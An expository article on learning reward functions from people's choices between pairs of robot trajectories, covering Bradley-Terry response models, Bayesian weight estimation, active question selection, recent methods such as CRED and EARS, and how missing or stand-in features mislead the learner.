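# Learning Reward Functions from Trajectory Comparisons: Hand-Coded Features and Learned Features

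## What a choice between two trajectories tells a learner

Reward learning from comparisons is a technique in robotics and machine learning for working out what a person wants a machine to do. The person watches two behaviours, for example in short clips of a car in traffic, and says which is better. From a series of these answers, an algorithm estimates a reward function, a formula that scores every behaviour, with higher scores for those the person likes more. A robot can then search for the behaviour with the highest score.

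The technique exists because people find reward functions hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as an example. A driver weighs following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and many other factors. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, neither believed he could confidently specify how much each factor should count.

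### A car on a three-lane road

Several research groups have studied this problem with the same small driving simulator. In the version used in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), the road has three lanes. A red car, which represents a human driver, always follows the same path from the right-hand lane into the middle one. The robot is a blue car, and the person sees two possible paths for it and picks one.

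The *state* is eight numbers that describe the scene at any moment: each car's position across the road, position along the road, heading and speed. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of driving with the steering that produced it. A *feature* is a number computed from a state or a trajectory. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) uses four features in this simulator, for distance to the closest lane, speed, heading, and distance to the other vehicle. A *weight* is how much a feature counts in the reward. Two people can care about the same four features and still want different driving, because one puts more weight on speed and the other on keeping clear of the red car.

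### Why people compare

Asking people to score each clip would be the most direct way to learn the reward, but people have trouble assigning such numbers, as Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found comparisons easier for people than scores in some domains, and just as useful for learning what they preferred.

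Demonstration, the other obvious method, has two difficulties. Sometimes people cannot perform the behaviour. A robot arm has many joints to control at once, and few people could safely demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, which was possible because a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to steer a robot through one. At other times people can perform the behaviour but want a machine to behave differently. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, cite their earlier study in which people thought they wanted an autonomous car to drive as they did but actually wanted a more defensive one. A reward fitted to their own driving would have made the car less defensive than they wanted.

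Each comparison carries very little information. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) note in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* that an answer provides at most one bit, because there are only two possible answers. Ten answers can separate at most 1,024 candidate reward functions, and only if every question splits the remaining candidates in half and the person never makes a mistake. A question that compares a crash with an uneventful drive provides almost no information, because nearly everyone would answer it the same way. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call the approach very inefficient because the function to be learned is continuous and has many dimensions, while the data are binary. But comparisons are quick to make. The contractors who worked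 for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to answer an average question.

Learning rewards from demonstrations came before learning them from comparisons. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for the best behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the inverse problem of finding a reward that would explain observed behaviour, and found that a large set of rewards usually explains the same behaviour. Abbeel and Ng then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features. According to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, replacing numerical rewards with comparisons. Sadigh and colleagues brought comparisons to continuous driving trajectories in 2017.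 In the same year, Christiano and colleagues fitted neural networks to people's choices between clips of Atari games and simulated robots. Later authors often cite their paper as a founding work of reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a central method for training language models, in which annotators usually compare two written responses to a prompt instead of two trajectories.

### What one answer says about the weights

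Write φ(x) for the list of features in state x, and w for the list of weights. The reward at one moment is w·φ(x): multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. For a whole trajectory, sum each feature over all the states and call the resulting list Φ. Then

R = w·Φ

This is a *linear reward*. Some researchers compute the features once for the whole trajectory, such as average speed or the smallest distance to another car. The formula stays the same, with those numbers in place of the sums.

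An example with invented numbers shows what a learner gets from an answer. Suppose that only two features matter, keeping speed and avoiding collisions, and that each is close to zero when all is well and negative otherwise. In trajectory A the blue car brakes and lets the red car in, which gives −1.5 for speed and −0.2 for collisions. In trajectory B it holds its speed and passes close by, which gives −0.1 and −1.4. A person whose weights are 1 for speed and 2 for collisions has

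R(A) = 1 × (−1.5) + 2 × (−0.2) = −1.9

R(B) = 1 × (−0.1) + 2 × (−1.4) = −2.9

and prefers A. The learner knows both lists of features and the answer "A", but not the weights. If people never made mistakes, the answer would mean that w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) is greater than zero. Here that comes to

−1.4 × (speed weight) + 1.2 × (collision weight) > 0

so, for positive weights, the collision weight must be more than about 1.17 times the speed weight. The true ratio of 2 satisfies this condition, but so do 1.2 and 50. Only further questions, about pairs of trajectories with other trade-offs, can narrow the range.

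The condition depends only on the difference in features between the two trajectories, which limits what a learner can infer from comparisons. If A and B keep to their lanes equally well, the lane feature cancels and the choice gives no information about its weight. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward also changes no choice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same point about reward models for language models, where pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which trajectory has the higher reward either, so Bıyık and Sadigh restrict the weight vector to a length of at most one.

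A more serious limit is that the features may omit the reason for the person's choice. Suppose the person chose A because the ride looked smoother, but no feature measures smoothness. The learner still derives the condition above from the choice and wrongly infers that the person cares a good deal about collisions.

### Allowing for mistakes

Real people hesitate, change their minds and misjudge clips. Under the strict condition a single mistaken answer could rule out the true weights for good. Researchers therefore use a *response model*, an assumed probability that the person chooses A given the rewards of both trajectories. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

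P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

In the example, the difference in reward is −1.9 − (−2.9) = 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the probability that the person picks A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other.

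Unlike under the strict condition, the overall size of the weights now matters. Doubling both weights in the example leaves A ahead of B but raises the probability of choosing A from 0.73 to 0.88. Larger weights therefore describe a person whose answers are more consistent and less like coin flips. Basu and colleagues represent consistency separately with a "rationality coefficient" that multiplies the rewards in the formula. A researcher can estimate only the product of that coefficient and the weights from the data, and so has to fix the scale of one to estimate the other.

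The Bradley–Terry model also implies that raters almost never make mistakes when one trajectory is far better than the other. Christiano and colleagues doubted this, since an inattentive rater gets easy questions wrong too. They added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps any predicted probability at or below 95%. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues use the similar probit model, which replaces the curve in the formula with the cumulative curve of a normal distribution.

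### What "linear" rules out

A linear reward is linear in its features, but the features can be any functions of the state. In the simulator of Katz and colleagues, the heading feature is the sine of the car's heading, and the collision penalty falls off exponentially with a squared measure of the distance between the cars. A weighted sum of such features can be highly nonlinear in the cars' positions and headings.

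A linear reward cannot represent one feature changing the value of another. Suppose a person wants to go fast on a clear road but slowly beside another car. With separate features for speed and distance, a given gain in speed adds the same reward wherever the other car is, so no choice of weights describes this person's preferences. A designer could fix this by adding a feature for speed near other cars, and the reward would still be linear in its features. Whether a linear reward is good enough therefore depends mostly on the list of features, which the designer has to write before seeing how people choose.

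One of three broad options for researchers is to keep the designer's features and learn only the weights. In the driving simulator, the learner then estimates four weights, and anyone can see from them what it has inferred the person cares about.

They can also keep the features but replace the weighted sum with a flexible function f, so that R = f(Φ). Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues use a Gaussian process for f, which is a probability distribution over functions that lets the data determine the shape of f. Such a function can represent the preferences of the driver who wants speed only on a clear road. But f still depends only on the designer's features, so two trajectories with identical features always get identical rewards.

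The remaining option is to learn features as well. Katz and colleagues add to the hand-coded features one more, which a neural network computes from the scene and which they fit to the person's own answers:

r = w₁·φ₁ + w₂φ₂

where φ₁ is the list of hand-coded features, φ₂ is the learned feature, and r is the reward at one moment. This is a *mixed model*. Christiano and colleagues went all the way and used no hand-coded features: their network computes the reward directly from observations and actions. Reward models for language models show that learned features and a linear reward can go together. Liu and colleagues describe a weighted sum over features that the language model itself computes from the text, 4,096 of them in the case of LLaMA 7B.

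More flexible models generally need more answers, but it is unclear how many more. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues write that neural-network rewards typically take tens of thousands of comparisons, and they cite both of the neural-network papers just described. Yet Christiano and colleagues report experiments on simulated robots with 700 human answers per task, and Katz and colleagues trained their single extra feature on 70 answers from each person. Tens of thousands may be right for harder tasks, but it is too high as a general rule. The number needed probably depends a good deal on how much of the reward the network has to supply.

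### Predicting choices and producing behaviour

A learned reward can succeed by predicting which trajectory a person will choose in comparisons not used to fit it. The share it predicts correctly is its *test accuracy*. It can also succeed by producing good behaviour when a robot searches for the trajectory with the highest learned reward and follows it. Katz and colleagues first counted correct predictions, then separately inspected the optimised trajectories to see whether they were safe and whether they differed from one person to the next.

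In simulations, the researcher knows the true weights and can measure behaviour exactly. Basu and colleagues use *regret*, the true reward lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one. Suppose the learner in the earlier example had wrongly settled on weights of 1 and 1. It would score A at −1.7 and B at −1.5, and send the car down B. Under the person's real weights, A scores −1.9 and B scores −2.9, so the regret is 1.0.

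Predicting choices and finding the best trajectory require different knowledge. To predict choices between arbitrary trajectories, a learner needs a reasonable reward for all of them, including the bad ones. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues treat finding the single best trajectory in a fixed environment as a separate problem, in which the exact ranking of the bad ones hardly matters. But that search can also end at a trajectory unlike any that the person has compared, and good test accuracy is weak evidence that the learned reward is right there. A wrong reward can also produce good behaviour. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it learns from, measured by the expert's own reward, even if it never recovers the expert's weights.

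## Fitting weights to hand-coded features

Most robotics researchers who learn weights for fixed features follow the same procedure. A designer writes the features and puts them on comparable scales. An algorithm then repeatedly asks a person which of two trajectories is better, updates its estimate of the weights from the answer, and uses the new estimate to choose the next pair. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh) describes a software library that implements this loop, with interchangeable parts for the type of question, the response model and the rule for choosing questions. The paper assumes a linear reward to keep the calculations over the weights tractable.

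### Writing and scaling the features

Katz and colleagues use four hand-coded features in the driving simulator.

| Feature | Computed from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | Distance from the centre of the nearest lane | Should be highest at the centre; as printed, rises with distance |
| Speed | The blue car's speed | Higher for better speeds |
| Heading | The blue car's heading, θ | sin θ |
| Collision | A scaled distance between the two cars, D | −exp(−D²), which is −1 when D is zero and close to 0 when the cars are far apart |

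Katz and colleagues design the features so that a higher value is always better, and therefore allow no negative weights. Their printed lane formula contradicts this because it would give a car more reward the further it strayed from its lane. The formula is most likely a misprint, but the README of their code repository, sisl's *FeatureLearningPrefs*, contains no feature formulas to check it against.

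When weights must be non-negative, fitting can't correct a feature that points in the wrong direction. If the lane feature is reversed, the best fit for someone who likes to stay in lane gives it a weight of zero, so the learned reward omits that preference. If weights could be negative, the direction of a feature would hardly matter, because fitting would reverse the sign of its weight.

Two features with the same name can also measure different things. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) also uses lane, speed, heading and distance to other vehicles in a driving simulator, but its distance feature is the minimum over the whole trajectory. No choice of weights can make this feature equivalent to a penalty that adds up over time, because the minimum is the same for one brief close pass as for several seconds of tailgating at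 that distance, while the accumulated penalty is larger for the tailgating.

Feature scaling also affects the result. If a designer measures distance in centimetres instead of metres, the feature becomes 100 times larger and its weight has to be 100 times smaller to express the same preference. An unconstrained fit would make this adjustment by itself, but researchers usually limit the length of the weight vector and often begin by treating all its directions as equally likely. Both choices treat one unit of each feature as equally important, which makes sense only if one unit is a comparable amount of each. A simple remedy is to divide each feature by its typical variation over a set of sample trajectories.

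### Logistic regression on feature differences

With a linear reward and Bradley–Terry answers, fitting the weights is a familiar statistical problem. Liu and colleagues show that it is a logistic regression on feature differences. For comparison i, let xᵢ be the features of the chosen trajectory minus those of the rejected one. The model gives the person's answer a probability of σ(w·xᵢ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The best-fitting weights maximise

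L(w) = log σ(w·x₁) + log σ(w·x₂) + … + log σ(w·xₙ)

Unlike an ordinary logistic regression, this one has no intercept. An intercept would represent a habit of picking, say, whichever clip is on the left.

The slope of L shows how each answer changes the weights. Comparison i contributes

(1 − σ(w·xᵢ)) × xᵢ

so it moves the weights towards the features in which the chosen trajectory was better. The size of the push is the probability that the current weights gave to the other answer. Suppose the current weights are 2 for speed and 1 for collisions, and the person picks a trajectory that is 0.5 worse on speed and 0.6 better on collisions. The model gave that choice a probability of only 0.40, so the push is 0.60 × (−0.5, 0.6), or about (−0.30, 0.36). The speed weight falls and the collision weight rises. Had the model already expected the answer with a probability of 0.99, the push would have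 been sixty times smaller.

L is a concave function of the weights, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. With few answers, however, L may have no maximum. If some weight vector puts every pair in the right order, scaling it up raises the predicted probability of every answer, so L keeps rising as the weights grow. This happens easily with four features and a handful of consistent answers. Limiting the length of w stops the weights from growing indefinitely.

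The optimiser also returns only the best-fitting weight vector, even though many quite different vectors fit almost as well after five answers. An algorithm that chooses the next question needs those alternatives too.

### Keeping a distribution over the weights

Katz and colleagues, like most of the researchers in this area, therefore keep a probability distribution over the weights and update it by Bayes' rule after every answer:

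new probability of w ∝ P(answer | pair, w) × old probability of w

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The distribution after the answers so far is the *posterior*, and the one before any answers is the *prior*. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a uniform prior over all weight vectors of length at most one.

Suppose the features are again speed and collisions, and the only two candidates for the weights are (1, 2), for a person who cares more about collisions, and (2, 1), for one who cares more about speed. Each candidate starts with a probability of 0.50. In the first pair, A's features minus B's are (0.5, −0.6), so A is better on speed and worse on collisions. The person chooses B. In the second pair, the difference is (0.2, −0.5), and the person chooses B again.

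| | Weights (1, 2) | Weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Opening pair: reward of A minus reward of B | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| Probability of choosing B | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Probability of these weights after the answer | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Next pair: reward of A minus reward of B | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Probability of choosing B | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Probability of these weights after the answer | 0.69 | 0.31 |

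The first answer raises the probability of (1, 2) from 0.50 to 0.62, because 0.67/(0.67 + 0.40) is about 0.62. The second raises it only to 0.69, because both candidates favoured B in that pair, so the choice of B was weaker evidence for one over the other. A pair with a difference of (0, 0) would change nothing, since both candidates would give each answer a probability of 0.5. A pair with a difference of (0.5, 0.5), in which A is better by the same amount on both features, would also change nothing, because both candidates give A an advantage of 1.5 and so make the same prediction.

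The limit on the length of w also affects how quickly the distribution changes. Both candidates have a length of √5, or about 2.24, which exceeds the usual limit of one. If we shrink them to a length of one and keep the response model the same, the same two answers raise the probability of the candidate that weights collisions more heavily only to 0.59. Shorter weights imply that the person answers less consistently, so their answers are weaker evidence. Setting the limit at one therefore also makes an assumption about how noisy people's answers are, unless the response model includes a separate coefficient for consistency or the features are scaled to compensate.

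With four continuous weights in place of two candidates, the posterior has no simple formula, and rescaling it exactly would require an integral over all possible weight vectors. Researchers instead draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The Metropolis version starts at some weight vector and proposes a small random step to another. If the posterior is higher there, the chain moves. If it is lower, the chain moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old, and otherwise stays. After many steps, the chain has spent time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. This procedure uses only ratios, so it doesn't need the integral. In the example, a proposal to go from (1, 2) to (2, 1) after both answers would be accepted with a probability of 0.31/0.69, or about 0.46. The chain never moves outside the length limit, because the prior is zero there.

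Katz et al. and Tung et al. both use an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which adjusts the size and direction of its proposed steps based on the samples drawn so far. The average of the samples can serve as the estimate of the weights, and the spread of the samples shows how uncertain that estimate is.

A few initial demonstrations can provide a non-uniform prior over the weights. In their 2021 article, Bıyık and colleagues give more prior probability to weights under which the demonstrations earn a high reward. They prove that collecting demonstrations before comparisons yields at least as much information as the reverse order if the algorithm chooses its questions by information gain. A demonstration is equally informative before or after the comparisons, but having it first helps the algorithm choose better questions.

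### What the answers cannot determine

Collecting more answers can't identify a constant offset in the reward or separate the scale of the weights from the person's consistency. Comparisons between two people should therefore use the ratios between weights. If one person's weights are all twice as large as another's, that person could have stronger preferences or just answer more consistently.

Liu and colleagues describe a more troublesome case, in which some combination of features never differs between the two trajectories of a pair. Suppose that in every question the faster trajectory also passes closer to the red car, and that trajectory A loses on collisions exactly what it gains on speed. Every difference then has the form (t, −t), and the reward difference is −t under weights of both (1, 2) and (2, 3). Both sets of weights therefore predict every answer equally well, as does any other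 set in which the collision weight is larger by one.

The ambiguity is harmless while new questions have the same form, but it matters once a trajectory separates the features. For a feature difference of (1, −0.6), weights of (1, 2) give A a disadvantage of 0.2, while weights of (2, 3) give it an advantage of 0.2. A robot searching for the best trajectory could easily encounter such a case. The posterior samples at least reveal the problem, because they remain as spread out in the ambiguous direction as the prior allows, whereas a single fitted vector doesn't show which directions are uncertain.

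### How the error falls with more comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound on the error of the best-fitting weights. For d features and n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here ŵ is the fitted vector, w* is the true one and C is a constant. The subscript Σ indicates that the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted difference in reward, taken over all pairs of trajectories in the data, rather than the ordinary distance between the two vectors. The bound therefore limits the typical error on questions like those the person has answered. If the features of the two trajectories in a pair never differ in some direction, the weights can be wrong in that direction by any amount without adding to the left-hand side.

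The bound shows how the number of comparisons has to grow, but calculating how many are enough requires a value for C. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. For a 95% guarantee, log(1/δ) is about 3, so the numerator is about 7 with four features and 43 with forty. Forty features would therefore need roughly six times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. This is a good reason to use few features, as long as they are the right ones.

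Zhu and colleagues make the strong assumptions that the true reward is exactly linear in features the researcher already knows and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. They also assume that the feature and weight vectors have limited length and that the weights sum to zero, which removes one source of ambiguity. The comparisons come from a dataset collected before fitting begins, whereas the algorithms in robotics choose each pair based on earlier answers. The bound is best read as a guide to how difficulty grows with the number of features. If a feature is missing, more data will not fix the problem, because the reward is no longer linear in the known features.

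Even when all the assumptions hold, a small error on the compared pairs does not guarantee good behaviour. For a simpler setting with one decision at a time, Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which the action with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 in expectation, however many comparisons there are. This happens because the fit can greatly overestimate the reward of actions that are rare in the data. A "pessimistic" version of the fit lowers the estimated reward of poorly covered actions. Under an assumption about which actions the data cover, its shortfall shrinks at the same rate as the bound above.

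### Choosing the next pair

A person will answer perhaps a few dozen questions, so they should be chosen carefully. Sadigh and colleagues proposed *volume removal*. The weight vectors that are still plausible can be pictured as a solid ball. If people made no mistakes, each answer would cut the ball with a plane through its centre and rule out everything on one side. The algorithm selects the pair of trajectories whose comparison is expected to remove the most volume. Because real answers are noisy, it lowers the probability of weight vectors that disagree with an answer instead of discarding them.

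Sadigh and colleagues also constructed the trajectories from scratch. Their algorithm searches over continuous driving behaviour for an informative pair that obeys the car's dynamics. In their driving simulations, it converged on the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new trajectories. Other implementations simplify the search. The APReL library, for example, picks pairs from a fixed set of trajectories. Nearly all of these methods choose one question at a time, because planning the best sequence in advance is computationally intractable in general.

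Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in volume removal. Let p be the probability that the person picks A, averaged over the current distribution of weights. For a question with two options, volume removal gives a score of

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

which is highest, at 0.5, when p is exactly one half. There are two very different ways to reach that value. Half of the plausible weight vectors may clearly favour A and the other half clearly favour B, in which case the answer rules out half of them. Or every weight vector may give A a probability of one half, in which case the answer is a coin flip and rules out nothing. Two identical trajectories always produce the coin flip, so they always achieve the highest possible score.

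*Information gain* separates the two cases. It measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights, in bits, and Bıyık and colleagues write it as a difference:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

H is entropy, which for a two-way question is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term measures how uncertain the algorithm currently is about the answer, and the second measures how unsure a person with known weights would be. A question scores high only if the algorithm can't predict the answer but the person finds it easy to give.

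We can score three pairs of trajectories with the two candidate weight vectors from the earlier example, giving each vector a probability of one half. One is the first pair from that example, and the last has the same trade-off with ten times the difference.

| A minus B | Chance of A under (1, 2) | Chance of A under (2, 1) | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5000 | 0 |
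| (0.5, −0.6) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.4976 | 0.05 |
| (5, −6) | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.4999 | 0.93 |

Volume removal ranks the pair of identical trajectories first by a tiny margin, while information gain ranks it last. Information gain scores the pair with the large difference at nearly one bit, the most an answer can provide.

Volume removal had still worked reasonably well in earlier experiments, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the search usually stopping at a local optimum before it finds the useless global one. But the pairs it found could be hard to tell apart. In their example, a household robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate and treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. A method that splits the range in half would ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. In simulations, information gain led to faster learning than volume removal,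 with about the same amount of computing per question. In a study with a real robot arm, people also rated its questions as easier.

The theoretical guarantees are weaker than they first appeared. Sadigh and colleagues proved that choosing one question at a time removes nearly as much volume as the best sequence would. But Bıyık and colleagues pointed out in a 2021 article that this volume belongs to the distribution before rescaling, so removing it doesn't necessarily mean learning anything. The pair of identical trajectories is an example. Bıyık and colleagues had claimed a similar guarantee for information gain in their 2019 paper, but in the 2021 article they stated that no such guarantee holds, because the mathematical property behind it fails when each question depends on earlier answers. The case for information gain therefore rests on the experiments and on how well it handles cases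 like those in the table.

The algorithm can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. It subtracts a penalty for each question, such as for the person's time, from the expected gain, and stops once no available question's gain exceeds its penalty. The penalty has to be in the same units as the gain, so someone has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth. A simpler way to handle hard questions is to let people answer "About Equal", which Bıyık and colleagues include in the APReL library. That answer is also informative, since it favours weights under which the two rewards are close.

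A researcher who only wants to find the best trajectory can instead choose questions by the regret that a wrong guess would cause. If computing a new question while the person waits is too slow, Bıyık and Sadigh's batch method can prepare several at once. The ten highest-scoring pairs would be near-copies of the same question, so the batch has to balance information against variety. One of their procedures finds the two most similar questions among the good candidates, deletes the less informative one, and repeats until the batch is the right size. The person waits less but has to answer more questions in total, because all the questions in a batch are chosen before any are answered.

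### Recent methods that keep the linear reward

Researchers were still using linear rewards in 2026. Two recent papers keep the reward linear but improve the questions, and both address features that vary too little between trajectories.

Tung and colleagues' method, CRED, varies the environment as well as the pair of trajectories being compared. For example, a delivery robot might have to learn how much a customer dislikes grass, gravel or asphalt. If no sensible route on the current map crosses grass, no pair of routes will reveal the weight for grass. CRED can change the surfaces on an imagined map until the choice of route depends on that weight.

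The algorithm has two nested searches. The inner search takes a fixed map, samples many weight vectors from the posterior and keeps a few that point in very different directions. It computes the best route under each of these, so every route in a question is optimal for some plausible weights, which random routes seldom are. It then calculates the information gain of every pair of routes and keeps the pair with the highest gain. The outer search tries different maps, using the highest gain found on each map so far to choose the next one.

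Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users in each of three tasks: landing a spacecraft, moving a cup across a cluttered table, and delivering food by road. They measured the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. Correlation suits this test because it ignores the reward's offset and scale, which comparisons cannot fully determine. CRED reached 0.998 for landing, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for delivery. A method that built its questions around the current average weights levelled off at around 0.6.

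In a later study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each method. The median correlation for the table task was 0.97 with CRED, 0.75 with random trajectories in random environments, and 0.51 with questions built around the average weights. For the delivery task, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between CRED and random trajectories in the table task. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer. CRED's main drawback is computing time, since each question requires a search within a search.

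Six questions is impressively few, but the study did not test whether a linear reward fits what people want. Tung and colleagues told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, and defined the correct reward as a weighted sum of the same features the learner used. The results are good evidence that CRED finds weights quickly when the features are right, but they do not show how it performs when people care about something the features leave out.

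Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, use no trajectories. Their method, EARS, is meant for problems such as setting pandemic restrictions, where trying out bad policies to create comparisons would be expensive or dangerous. Two language models, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, hold a structured conversation and produce a short list of features as Python functions, with a guess at the range of each. The formulas then stay fixed, so the rest of the procedure is the same as with features that a person wrote.

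EARS generates imagined trajectories as lists of feature values, drawing each value at random from its range. For example, a question might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. Because the features vary independently, no combination of them is permanently hidden, unlike when speed and collisions always changed together, but many of the imagined trajectories could never happen. EARS also limits its questions to pairs that differ in at most two features, to try to make them easier to judge.

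Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway traffic, with two true rewards for each. They scored each learned reward by how closely its ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, with 1 for a perfect match. In one test, a language model read a realistic description of the goals and answered the comparisons itself. For the insulin reward that put health risks first, EARS scored 0.85, while a reward function written entirely by a language model from the same description scored 0.27. EARS also did better in most of the other cases, but it did clearly worse on one of the traffic rewards.

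When simulated answers came from the true reward, EARS also needed no more comparisons than methods that learn from real trajectories, and often fewer. This result is harder to interpret because the competing methods fitted neural networks, so the advantage may come from the linear reward rather than the imagined trajectories. The simulated answers also came from a model that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had fitted to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories used for scoring, which probably favors EARS. The experiments with simulated answers used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons per reward, far more than most people would be willing to answer, and no human took part in any experiment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can give meaningful answers about physically impossible outcomes.

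## Finding out that the features are inadequate

A fitting algorithm returns weights even when the listed features leave out something the person cares about. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) warns that a robot with an incomplete list can misinterpret people's guidance and behave in ways nobody wanted.

Katz and colleagues distinguish features representative enough to model one person's reward from features expressive enough to show how people differ. A feature that measures the right thing can still fail if its formula has the wrong shape.

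### A missing feature

Suppose a person's true weights are 1 for speed and 2 for smoothness, but the designer has listed only speed as a feature. The person answers four equally common kinds of question and never makes a mistake.

| Trajectory A, compared with B | Speed and smoothness, A minus B | True reward, A minus B | Answer | Chance of A under the speed-only fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster but rougher | (1, −1) | −1 | B | 0.67 |
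| Faster and smoother | (1, 1) | 3 | A | 0.67 |
| Faster, equally smooth | (1, 0) | 1 | A | 0.67 |
| Equally fast, smoother | (0, 1) | 2 | A | 0.50 |

The speed-only model has one weight, w, so it gives A the same probability, σ(w), whenever A is faster by one unit. The person picks A in two thirds of those pairs, so the likelihood is highest when σ(w) = 2/3, which gives w = ln 2, or about 0.69. The fitted model predicts A whenever A is faster, and is wrong when A is also rougher. When the speeds are equal, it gives A a probability of 1/2, which counts as 0.5 in the accuracy. Its accuracy is (0 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4, or 62.5%.

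Four thousand answers in the same proportions would give the same weight and the same accuracy, but the posterior would narrow around 0.69. The learner would therefore become more certain of a model that is wrong in a quarter of cases and is no better than chance in another quarter. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, explain that a posterior shows which candidate reward is most likely, but not whether any of them is right.

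If the designer adds smoothness to the list, the model can predict all four answers with any positive speed weight and any larger smoothness weight.

### A listed feature that stands in for a missing one

Removing the pairs in which A is faster but rougher raises the speed-only model's accuracy to 2.5/3, or 83%, because the model is right whenever A is faster and at chance when the speeds are equal. The model no longer makes confident mistakes, and a researcher could easily accept it.

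Problems start when a robot searches for the trajectory with the highest learned reward. That reward depends only on speed, so the robot will choose a faster path no matter how rough it is. Suppose the fastest path gains one unit of speed over a gentler path but loses three units of smoothness. The robot takes the fastest path, and the regret under the person's true weights is 5.

Adding smoothness to the list would not fix this with the same data. Weights of (2, 1) predict the three remaining answers just as well as the true weights of (1, 2), because none of the remaining questions makes the person give up speed for smoothness. The learner needs both the feature and a question in which it conflicts with the other features.

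Speed could pass for smoothness here because A was never rougher when it was faster. A stronger correlation can hide the missing feature completely. Suppose that in every training pair the difference in smoothness is c times the difference in speed. The true difference in reward is then

1 × (speed difference) + 2 × c × (speed difference) = (1 + 2c) × (speed difference)

A speed-only model with a weight of 1 + 2c would predict this person's choices as well as the true reward does, even if the person sometimes made mistakes. If faster trajectories are also smoother (c = 1), the fitted speed weight is 3 instead of 1. If they are rougher (c = −1), the fitted weight is −1, and the person appears to dislike speed. Testing on more trajectories of the same kind would not reveal the problem, since the correlation holds there too.

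The weight of a stand-in feature changes when the trajectories change. Sadigh and colleagues warned in 2017 that a learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories in the training data. A researcher can check for a stand-in by fitting the weights separately to, say, questions about light traffic and questions about heavy traffic. If the list of features is complete and the person wants the same things in both, the ratios between the weights should agree, apart from sampling error. The same kind of correlation between features can also cause the opposite mistake, in which the learner rewards a distractor feature that the person doesn't care about.

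### Features too coarse to tell people apart

A set of features can produce sensible driving without capturing the differences between drivers. According to Katz and colleagues, the 2017 study by Sadigh and colleagues found similar reward functions for different participants. Katz and colleagues suggest that capturing personal driving preferences may require a more expressive set of features. But the participants may simply have had similar preferences.

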